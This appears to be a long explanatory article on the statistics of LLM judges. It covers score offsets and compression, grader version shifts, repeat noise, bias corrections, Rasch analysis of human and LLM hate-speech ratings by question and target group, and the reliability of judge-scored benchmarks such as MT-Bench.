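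Correcting a judge's average score doesn't guarantee the right number of passes. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with workers' ratings and removed almost all of the judges' average bias. Applying a threshold to the corrected scores still gave an acceptance rate that was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less. A constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well, so a correct pass rate is no evidence that the right cases passed.

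The auditor also expected offsets to distort the choice between judges, and registered a test of this. The test ranked the twelve judges by weighted kappa on half of the essays, then ranked them again after subtracting offsets estimated on the other half. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order, but the largest reversal was .029. Randomly shuffled corrections could easily produce reversals several times that size, and the threshold for a convincing result was .107. The test therefore did not show that offsets distort the ranking, although a test this strict could have missed real but modest changes.

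Halo is the tendency to let one overall impression affect the marks on every criterion. When LLMs and two human raters marked the same English essays on the same criteria, no LLM showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. This reversed another registered finding, in which LLMs appeared to show more halo than trained people. That finding came from comparing LLM marks on Portuguese essays with human marks on English ones.

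### Harsh on strong essays, generous to weak ones

Subtracting a fixed offset from a judge's scores assumes that the judge is equally harsh on good and bad work. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like compression, in which a judge bunches its scores toward the middle, though error in the human marks would produce some of the pattern on its own. The essays with the lowest marks include a disproportionate number that the human marked too low, and almost any other judge would score those higher. The reverse happens among the essays with the highest marks.

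The English essays allow a cleaner check because the auditor could sort them by the first rater's marks and measure the LLMs against the second rater, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting. All eleven judges compressed their scores on two of the four essay sets. There was no compression on the third set, and on the fourth, a set of long narratives, the typical judge spread its scores too widely. Where scores are compressed, an offset correction still leaves weak writers with too much credit and strong writers with too little. Because compression varies between sets, users have to check for it on their own essays.

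Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found compression with much smaller offsets. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual 0–100 scale. On average, the models' marks were only 0.8 to 4.2 points below the human marks. But they were nearly 12 points too high on assignments with human marks below 50, and nearly 12 points too low on first-class work (70 and above). Where the human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by about 3 on average. Instructing the models not to bunch their marks in the middle improved none of them and made Claude less accurate.

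All three models also erred in the same direction on 63 percent of the assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their scores was not reliably better than using the best model. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share an error that pooling can't remove. Having only one human mark per assignment weakens this evidence. If a human marked a good essay too low and all three models scored it correctly, the analysis would count three shared errors. Noise in the human marks also widens their spread, which makes the models' scores look more compressed than they are. Published correlations between British psychology markers run from .47 to .93, so the effect of this noise could be large or small.

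Stretching an LLM grader's scores to correct compression can make them less accurate. Corsi and colleagues first added 3.9 points to every mark Claude gave, which cut the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. They then stretched the marks to match the spread of the human marks, which raised the error to 7.6. Weighted kappa, however, improved at both steps, from .39 to .46 to .49.

The reason is that stretching also enlarges the judge's mistakes. A judge whose scores have the same mean and spread as the human scores has an error of

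*s* √(2(1 − *r*))

With the figures from the Portuguese essays, the formula gives an error of 177 points, against 154 for the linear rescaling that minimizes error. The August audit also tried equipercentile mapping, which reshapes a judge's whole distribution of scores to match the human one, and got an error of 178. The formula predicts almost the same error with unlimited anchors, although the auditor attributed it to overfitting to the anchors. Someone who needs a realistic number of top grades may accept the larger error, but the less spread-out scores from the error-minimizing rescaling are better for estimating the quality of a single essay.

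Matching the spread of judges' scores can also make poor judges look interchangeable. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 anchor conversations to adjust any judge's scores to the mean and standard deviation of human raters' scores, leaving the judge's ranking of conversations unchanged. On conversations from a different dataset, this cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. Yet when picking the conversation in which the caller's task went better, most of the judges did no better than a rule that always chose the shorter one.

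### When the grader changes version

Providers replace their models every few months, and an offset measured on one version may be wrong for the next. The August audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
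| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes are larger than chance would explain, and they have no common direction. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally able year groups would see scores drop by 133 points, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The auditor had predicted that such shifts would not change agreement between LLM and human, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs.

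Re-grading the same anchor essays with the new version shows the shift directly. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time, but the 19-point change needed about a hundred. A hundred anchor essays were also enough to correct the 133-point drop to within 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases.

The audit used models hosted by a provider, so a change in the serving software could account for part of each shift. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) avoided this by using three pairs of downloadable models whose weights could be frozen. The models scored proposals for machine learning research, and each pair changed in a different way. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly because of a change in offset. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations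 and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43, so the small average change of 0.11 describes neither group. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one.

An anchor set can show which of these has happened, but it can fix only the first. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear map from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals moved. Some of that movement is noise, since the top 30 percent changed substantially even when the same version scored the proposals twice. Changing versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on anchor cases before any switch. If the new judge no longer distinguishes between cases, the user should reject it. If the order has changed, the user should either rescore the old cases with the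 new judge or keep the old one.

They then tried the procedure on a commercial upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 anchors and by 0.73 on the larger pool, so the anchors underestimated the change. Correcting with them still reduced the share of proposals that the two versions placed on opposite sides of a threshold, from 33 to 19 percent.

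A company that monitors a product with an LLM judge can't tell from falling scores alone whether the product has become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) mixes anchors, which are old, fixed texts with human labels, into the stream of new cases. A change in the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so if those scores move, the judge has changed. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. Running a significance test after every new score, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed.

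### What averaging repeats buys

Averaging more repeats would have helped little in the essay audit. A single score from one judge typically differs from the panel's consensus on an essay by 98 points (the square root of the summed judge and repeat variances in the variance table). Averaging three repeats would reduce this to 92, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it to 88. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38 and 100 percent of the repeat variance, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's severity by more than 9 points.

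Repeated judgments matter more when the cases are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on the question. The verdicts varied mainly on about half of the questions, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, and hardly varied on the rest.

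A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87 percent of the time. The majority of three verdicts matched it 90 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent required eleven. On the unstable questions, reaching even 90 percent required fifteen. At temperature zero, the rate of minority verdicts fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the flips may be due to answer order rather than random variation between repeats, because Yagubyan varied the order of the two answers between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever came first.

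These figures use the judge's own settled opinion as the target, and that opinion may be wrong. Even with 50 votes each, the two models preferred different answers, or disagreed about whether there was a tie, on 7 of the 29 questions. More votes would make each model's verdict more certain but would not resolve these disagreements.

When the same judges scored the answers one at a time, repeat noise made up 44.7 percent of the variance, compared with 7.8 percent in the essay audit. The share was higher mainly because nearly all of Yagubyan's answers were good, so there was little real variation in quality. The noise itself was only somewhat larger. Yagubyan's repeats had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, and the essay graders' 43 points would be about 0.4 on such a scale.

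Consistency varies widely from task to task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models gave the same judgment on all three runs for only 61 percent of cases from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two small models grading short answers out of 100 gave identical scores on three runs for 92 and 97 percent of answers, but their correlations with human scores were only .34 and .28. The more consistent model was also less accurate, scoring 23 points too high on average.

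### Letting the correction depend on the case

An offset correction treats every essay alike, and rescaling looks only at the score. A further step is to ask what kind of text the LLM and the human disagree about. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge that does this. It assumes that each human mark reflects an underlying, continuous score, and that the LLM's underlying score is related to it by

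*LLM score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …*

The *x*'s are measurable features of the case, such as its length or the amount of bold text. Each *γ* is how much a feature raises or lowers the LLM's score beyond its effect on people's scores, and *β* captures scale use. People and the LLM have separate cutoffs for turning underlying scores into marks, like the thresholds in the Rasch model, and these cutoffs account for differences in leniency.

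Neither underlying score can be observed directly, so the fitting takes three steps. The user first obtains the probability that the LLM gives each possible mark, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking it many times (50 in the experiments). The user then searches for the underlying scores and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. Finally, the user fits a regression that predicts the available human marks from the LLM's underlying scores and the features. Solving the equation for the human score then gives a correction for cases no person has marked.

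Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the *γ* for length is −0.4, with length measured in standard deviations from the average. Two responses each get an underlying score of 0.6 from the LLM. The predicted human score is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for a response of average length and (0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 2.0 for one that is one standard deviation longer. An ordinary offset correction would have given the two responses equal scores.

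Maia Polo and colleagues tested six LLM judges on responses from BigGen Bench, where people rate answers against a rubric, and on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better one. All six gave longer responses less credit than people did. This is compatible with the usual complaint that LLM judges favor length, because *γ* measures a difference from human taste, and people may favor length even more. The labelers who compared summaries for OpenAI, for example, also preferred longer ones. On Chatbot Arena, the LLMs also gave less credit than users for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

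In the variance table, the features move part of a judge's idiosyncrasy from unexplained to predictable, though how much is less certain. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge improved on the LLMs' raw judgments even with every *γ* set to zero, and Maia Polo and colleagues report that the biggest gains came without any features. Most of the practical benefit therefore came from correcting cutoffs and scale, which is close to what an anchor set already does.

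Bridge also depends on measuring the right features. If a judge penalizes an unmeasured feature, Bridge either leaves the penalty in place or attributes it to a correlated feature that was measured. The British assignments suggest some features to measure in essays. The three models' combined marks correlated reliably with 20 of 33 measures, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, while the human marks correlated reliably with only five. Like any correction based on anchors, Bridge reproduces the errors in its human labels.

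*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) takes a similar idea further for judges that compare two answers. It adjusts the judge's stated confidence to match the rate of human preference within many overlapping groups of cases, rather than fitting one coefficient per feature. A group might contain pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. The user can name some groups, and the method can find others from a numerical representation of the text. On five benchmarks, this reduced bias in both kinds of group and made the judge more accurate. The guarantee is strongest for the named groups and weakens for the others to the extent that the representation misses both what defines the group and the pattern of the judge's mistakes.

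## Hate-speech ratings by humans and LLMs

Features of a response's form, such as length and bold text, help predict where an LLM's ratings will differ from people's. Judges may also react to what a text is about. Hate speech is a good subject for studying this because raters have to decide whom a comment targets as well as how hateful it is, and researchers can record both answers. The social media comments discussed here were written by people, but an LLM rates them in much the same way as it would rate AI outputs.

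### Eleven thousand raters on one scale

*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, rated by 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers named the groups each comment targeted and answered ten questions about it. Nine cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends the group. The tenth asks whether the comment is hate speech. A many-facet Rasch model combines the answers into one hatefulness score per comment, on a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

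There were too many comments for every worker to rate all of them, so each worker rated 26. Six came from a small reference set that hundreds of people rated, and the other twenty typically had four raters each. These overlaps connect all the raters, so the model can estimate everyone's severity on one scale.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), who built the corpus, reject agreement between raters as the test of quality in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. If one rater sees hate more readily than another, the two should give different answers about the same comment. Raters may also agree because they share a bias. The builders want each rater to apply her own standard consistently, so that a single severity figure describes her well and the model can adjust for it.

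They checked this with a fit statistic, which compares how much a rater's answers differ from the model's predictions with how much they would be expected to differ by chance. They dropped raters whose answers were much more erratic or much more uniform than expected, along with those who rarely identified a target group or failed other checks. That left 7,619 raters, about two thirds of the original number.

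The argument works well for offsets, but the fit statistic can't distinguish a careless rater from one with firm views about particular groups. Both raters' scores look erratic under a model that gives each rater a single severity. Kennedy and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, noting that some raters might be harsher on sexist comments, for example, and that an extended model could detect and correct for this.

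### Nine LLMs on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine LLMs the ten questions. To compare the LLMs with people, they used 70 reference comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each LLM's severity. Because the same comments anchor every LLM, the zero point can't shift between analyses, whereas it could in the reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings.

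Severity has a confusing meaning here because a severe rater, like a severe examiner, gives low marks, and a low mark on this scale means a less hateful comment. More severe raters are therefore less likely to call a comment hateful.

| LLM | Severity (logits) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 |
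| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 |

All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human, meaning they were more likely to rate the same text as hateful. Severity also varied among the LLMs. Llama's was 1.09 logits lower than GPT-5.4's, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times as high.

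More capable models tended to be closer to people in severity. Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The index accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company often differed widely. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that capable models may make finer judgments, but that changes in training over time or the spread of reasoning models could also explain the trend. Many of the 33 are successive versions of the same model family, so capability is hard to separate from release date.

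The LLMs put the comments in nearly the same order as people did. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from only the LLMs' ratings of 5,990 comments, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores. Kennedy and colleagues had chosen comments from across the whole range of hatefulness, which makes their order easier to agree on than the order of news summaries that are all broadly competent. Even with such a high correlation, LLM and human ratings can still differ greatly on particular questions and groups.

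### Questions that LLMs read differently

An interaction term measures such a difference by letting a rater's severity vary with some feature of the task:

*severity on this question = general severity + interaction term*

The sum of an LLM's general severity and its interaction term replaces severity in the Rasch equation. If an LLM has a general severity of −0.5 and an interaction term of +0.7 on the genocide question, its severity on that question is +0.2. It tends to choose more hateful answers in general, but less hateful ones on the genocide question. If the term is zero, the LLM's general severity is enough to predict its answers to the question. Raising *e* to the value of a term converts it to an odds ratio. A term of +0.7 gives an odds ratio of 2, which halves the odds of the more hateful answer.

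Ten questions and nine LLMs give 90 such terms, 30 of which differed significantly from zero. All nine LLMs had negative terms on the direct question of whether a comment is hate speech, so they said yes even more readily than their low severity predicts. The terms were generally positive on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

Individual comments suggest why people and LLMs disagree. In one, the writer swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language. About 65 percent of people called it dehumanizing, but only two of the nine LLMs did. Another describes violence against disabled people. People and LLMs agreed that it was violent, but 75 percent of people also called it genocidal, while only one of the nine LLMs did. Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that LLMs take the wording of the extreme questions more literally than people do. They also suspect that safety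 training leads LLMs to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a targeted group.

The literal reading isn't obviously worse. The genocide question asks whether a comment calls for deliberately killing a large group of people, and a comment can be violent without doing that. People's general impression of a comment may be affecting all their answers, as in the halo effect among essay raters. In the original corpus, answers to the violence and genocide questions had a correlation of 0.93. Some correlation is expected, since a call for genocide is also a call for violence, but the figure is also consistent with a halo effect. An interaction term measures a departure from the human ratings, whether or not those ratings follow the question.

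The LLMs also had trouble with the answer options on these extreme questions. In a working rating scale, the thresholds rise, so it takes a more hateful comment to move a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" than from "neither" to "agree". In the earlier example with thresholds of −1 and +1, a summary at the center of the scale got the middle of three scores 58 percent of the time. If the thresholds are reversed, it gets the middle score only 16 percent of the time and each end score 42 percent. The middle option is then never the most likely, however hateful the comment, and the scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

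Sachdeva and Boudol found that the LLMs' thresholds were in the right order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack or defense. Insult and status each had one pair reversed, and the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no general order. Human ratings had similar problems, and the human scale reduces those last three questions to two answers each. The LLMs still agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so high agreement doesn't show that judges are using all five points of a scale.

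Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, made most of the LLMs more severe. The change was significant for the four least capable of the nine, Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, whose odds of giving the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 and 1.84. The largest change, 0.61 logits for GPT-OSS, would move it from −0.76 to −0.15, close to where GPT-5.4 was with the original order. The reversed prompt also omitted an example of dehumanization from the original, so the order may not explain the whole change.

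Asking one question at a time had less effect on most models, and their order of severity stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.854). MiniMax, however, became 0.63 logits less severe. These shifts are changes in offset, so a user can correct for them by measuring severity with the exact prompt that the LLM will use later.

### Groups that a comment targets

Human raters' severity also varies with the group that a comment targets. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) estimated raters' severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people, using 4,276 raters from the corpus who had rated both kinds. For the typical Black rater, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high for comments targeting Black people as for equally hateful comments targeting white people. For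 the typical white rater, they were 0.97 times as high. In a further analysis with interaction terms, most individual raters showed no statistically reliable lean, but 26 comments per person are enough to detect only a strong lean.

An LLM can rate thousands of comments, so its leanings are much easier to measure. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a term for each combination of nine LLMs and fourteen target groups, using the 5,990 comments. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. (The share is higher than for the questions, but this analysis had far more comments, so it could detect smaller effects.)

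All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' general severity predicts, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally gave lower hate ratings than predicted, while the less capable ones all gave higher ratings. Llama and Grok had the most significant terms.

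The human ratings may account for some of these differences. If raters tended to underrate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, an unbiased LLM would look oversensitive. This could have happened, because raters in the corpus tended to be more sensitive to comments about their own group, and groups with few raters would have had less influence on the scores. All nine LLMs differ from people in the same direction, which could mean that either the LLMs or the people share an error.

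Comments about different groups also differ in other ways, such as their slang and the kinds of insult they contain. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) avoids this problem by using 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group they name. A group's excess error is the error on its version of a template minus the average error on the other six versions, averaged over all templates.

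They tested four LLMs: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful statements) above 0.95 on the full suite. But Hy4 missed about 9 percent of the hateful statements about women (30 of 325), which was 8.3 percentage points more than it missed when the same statements were about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed only two hateful statements about women.

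The LLMs' explanations differed too. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the version about trans people hate speech because it targeted them for their gender identity. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, it called the statement personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. A moderator reading these explanations would see the criterion Hy4 gave, although that may not be what caused the verdict.

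Clearer instructions helped little. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women then fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both drops could be due to chance. Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points as it began to reject cases because the definition doesn't mention immigration status.

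False alarms depended more on which sentences were used. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Eight of GLM's thirteen false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. Some of the group differences in Sachdeva and Boudol's natural comments could have a similar cause.

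### What one offset per judge leaves behind

Suppose an LLM has interaction odds ratios of 0.7 for group A and 1.4 for group B. Without these interactions, two equally hateful comments, one about each group, would each get a "yes" half of the time. The interactions change the odds of a yes to 1/0.7 for the comment about A and 1/1.4 for the comment about B, which are rates of 59 and 42 percent. Raising the LLM's severity until A's rate is 50 percent would lower B's to 33 percent, so no single offset can correct both rates.

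Averaging repeated ratings would only make the estimates of 59 and 42 percent more precise. Sachdeva and Boudol took one rating per comment from each LLM, so they could not separate repeat noise from a stable reaction to a particular comment. But random noise tends to average out over the many comments about a group, so it can't easily explain a significant group term. Wang and Song ran their LLMs at temperature zero, and when Hy4 missed a hateful statement, it also tended to miss misspelled versions of it. These are signs of a stable pattern rather than random error in a single run.

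Group leanings distort results most when someone uses the ratings to compare groups. A judge's general severity affects every group, so it largely cancels in a comparison, but a leaning toward one group remains. A researcher who used Hy4 to measure online abuse would undercount hatred of women relative to other kinds of hatred, and Hy4's high overall accuracy would not reveal the error.

Using several LLMs removes some leanings but not others. Leanings on comments about Black people went in both directions, so they would partly cancel in an average of the nine LLMs. The leaning on comments about Muslims would remain because all nine share it. Wang and Song also found 26 test items that all four of their LLMs got wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7. In 24 of these, the LLMs flagged abuse that targeted no protected group, such as "You are human garbage". This fits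 Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that LLMs apply the hate-speech label broadly.

A better correction would give each LLM a separate offset for each target group. This would mainly require human ratings. With thirty anchor comments per group, fourteen groups would need 420 comments, but the same comments could be used for every LLM. The user must also know which group a new comment targets. Sachdeva and Boudol used only comments on which at least 75 percent of human raters agreed about the target, so they did not test how well group terms describe comments with a disputed target.

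Who rates the anchors also matters. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling raters' leanings bias, because they see no agreed true rating to measure bias against. Where groups differ, they would train raters from the majority to be as sensitive as the people targeted. By that standard, an LLM that rates comments about Muslims as more hateful than the general pool of raters does may need no correction, and adjusting it to anchors rated by that pool could make its ratings worse.

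## Benchmarks scored by LLM judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that developers use to compare AI systems. When the answers are open-ended, an LLM judge often scores them, and each system's average score determines its rank on a leaderboard. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes most of the effect of a judge's unusual scores on individual responses, but it doesn't remove a consistent tendency to score one system's writing style higher or lower. This tendency, called a system-by-judge interaction, shifts all of that system's scores, much as a judge's bias about a target group affects its scores for every comment about that group.

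### Five models score one another

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark. The same five models then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. They were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each column below is a judge:

| System | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Llama | Qwen | Mean |
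|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9.88 | 8.20 | 8.68 | 8.98 | 8.02 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 9.71 | 8.67 | 8.49 | 8.81 | 7.91 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 9.62 | 7.91 | 8.52 | 9.06 | 7.96 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 8.58 | 6.90 | 7.26 | 8.71 | 7.87 | 7.86 |
| Qwen | 7.16 | 6.09 | 5.99 | 8.39 | 8.02 | 7.13 |
| Judge's offset | +0.77 | −0.66 | −0.43 | +0.57 | −0.26 | |

As a judge, Gemini gives scores that average 1.2 points higher than Claude's. The two judges still rank the systems almost identically, because a constant offset cancels when the systems are compared.

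GPT gave its own answers 8.67, which is 0.61 more than the 8.06 predicted by its mean as a system (8.72) and its offset as a judge (−0.66). Its score for Claude is within 0.05 of the prediction. GPT therefore leads Claude by 0.76 points when GPT is the judge, but by only about 0.1 on the panel's average. Asking 8,000 questions instead of 80 would measure GPT's preference for its own answers more precisely but would not remove it from the scores.

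Gemini, GPT and Claude each rank first with at least one judge. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly picked one judge at random to score everything, the winner differed from the full panel's in 51 percent of draws. Many of these reversals are between systems with nearly equal scores, since the top three are within 0.14 points of one another. The best system has a larger lead on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions, and using a single judge there changed the winner in 20 percent of draws.

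### The ceiling for a single judge

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out how far such preferences limit a benchmark and measured them with about 350,000 judgments. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand built from questions that separated systems well in a trial. The public sets covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine LLM judges scored every response three times from 0 to 5, with one general instruction to rate overall quality.

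The statistical model extends the earlier sum of terms. A score now contains a term for the system, one for the question and one for the judge, a term for each way of combining them, and repeat noise. When all systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, only the terms that involve the system affect comparisons. With *q* questions, *j* judges and *r* repeats, they leave an error in each system's average of

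*error variance = system-by-question/q + system-by-judge/j + system-by-question-by-judge/(q × j) + repeat noise/(q × j × r)*

Reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, as this population of judges sees them:

*reliability = system variance ÷ (system variance + error variance)*

Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. Now suppose there is one judge and the number of questions grows without limit. Every error term with *q* in its denominator shrinks to zero, and only the system-by-judge term is left. Reliability therefore approaches a ceiling of

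*system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)*

For MT-Bench with the nine-judge panel, the ceiling is 0.600, so the system-by-judge variance is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the system variance. Averaging two judges halves this ratio to one third and raises the ceiling to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Averaging three reduces it to two ninths and raises the ceiling to 1/(1 + 2/9) = 0.82. The same calculation on the five-by-five table gives a single-judge ceiling of about 0.57, although five systems are too few for a firm estimate.

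Three judges are thus enough to reach 0.8 with unlimited questions, but Anand finds that it takes 25 judges when there are only 30 questions. This is because systems differ in which questions they do well on, and adding judges doesn't reduce the effect of which questions the benchmark happens to include.

Anand's variances for MT-Bench are 0.044 for systems and 0.286 for system-by-question. For a reliability of 0.8, the error variance can be at most a quarter of the system variance, or 0.011. With 30 questions, the system-by-question term is 0.286/30 = 0.0095, which leaves only 0.0015 for all the terms that more judges would reduce. Those terms total about 0.039 for a single judge, so reducing them to 0.0015 takes 0.039/0.0015 = 26 judges, close to Anand's figure from unrounded numbers. The same calculation gives five judges for MT-Bench's full 80 questions and three for about 300 questions.

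### The choice of panel and instructions

Six of the nine judges were current models, from two companies and at three levels of capability. Anand added the other three to see what they would do: a deliberately weak judge, an older model of the kind that many published papers used, and a second copy of one of the six, served through a different provider. Leaving these three out raises every ceiling:

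| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

"Judges needed" is the number of judges required to bring reliability to 0.8 with 30 questions and three repeats. Anand treats the result from the six current judges as the main one, since nobody would use the other three. Anand says a single judge from that panel still can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench, but the estimated ceiling of 0.798 has a 95 percent interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below 0.8.

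Results from the six judges may also understate the disagreement among current models, because the judges come from only two companies. In a separate test with five open models, Anand adjusted for scale use and found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Two copies of the same judge hardly disagreed, so running one model through several providers adds almost no independent opinion.

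The ceiling depends on the systems as well as the judges, because any reliability ratio rises when the things being scored differ more, even if the judge is no better. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with another common reliability coefficient. In simulations with a fixed judge error rate of 4.7 percent, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Anand's 42 systems range from 2024 models to current ones, and much of the difference between them comes from their prompt configurations. Ranking the 14 models instead of the 42 systems lowers the nine-judge ceiling for MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.404. Someone comparing two leading models shouldn't expect the reliability that a benchmark achieves over a wide range of systems.

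Better instructions can raise the ceiling without adding judges. MT-Bench has its own scoring template, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers for the math, reasoning and coding questions. Anand compared this template with the general 0–5 instruction, using the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges. With the template, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8 to 8.4 percent, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. (The ceiling for six current judges is also 0.798, by coincidence.) Because the template, the scale and the reference answers all changed together, we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

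A benchmark can also use several judges with little extra compute by rotating them. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of spending five judge calls per MT-Bench question. When all five judges scored the same response, the winner differed from the full panel's in 27 percent of simulated runs. When the system wrote five responses and a different judge scored each one in rotation, this fell to 20 percent. Under rotation, each judge scores each system equally often, so its offset and its average preference for that system balance out relative to the panel. Rotation also averages over more of the random variation in the system's responses.

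None of this removes errors that the judges share. Anand found that response length explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks, so judges that all overrate long answers could agree closely on a wrong ranking. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the largest design.

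### Minimum detectable differences

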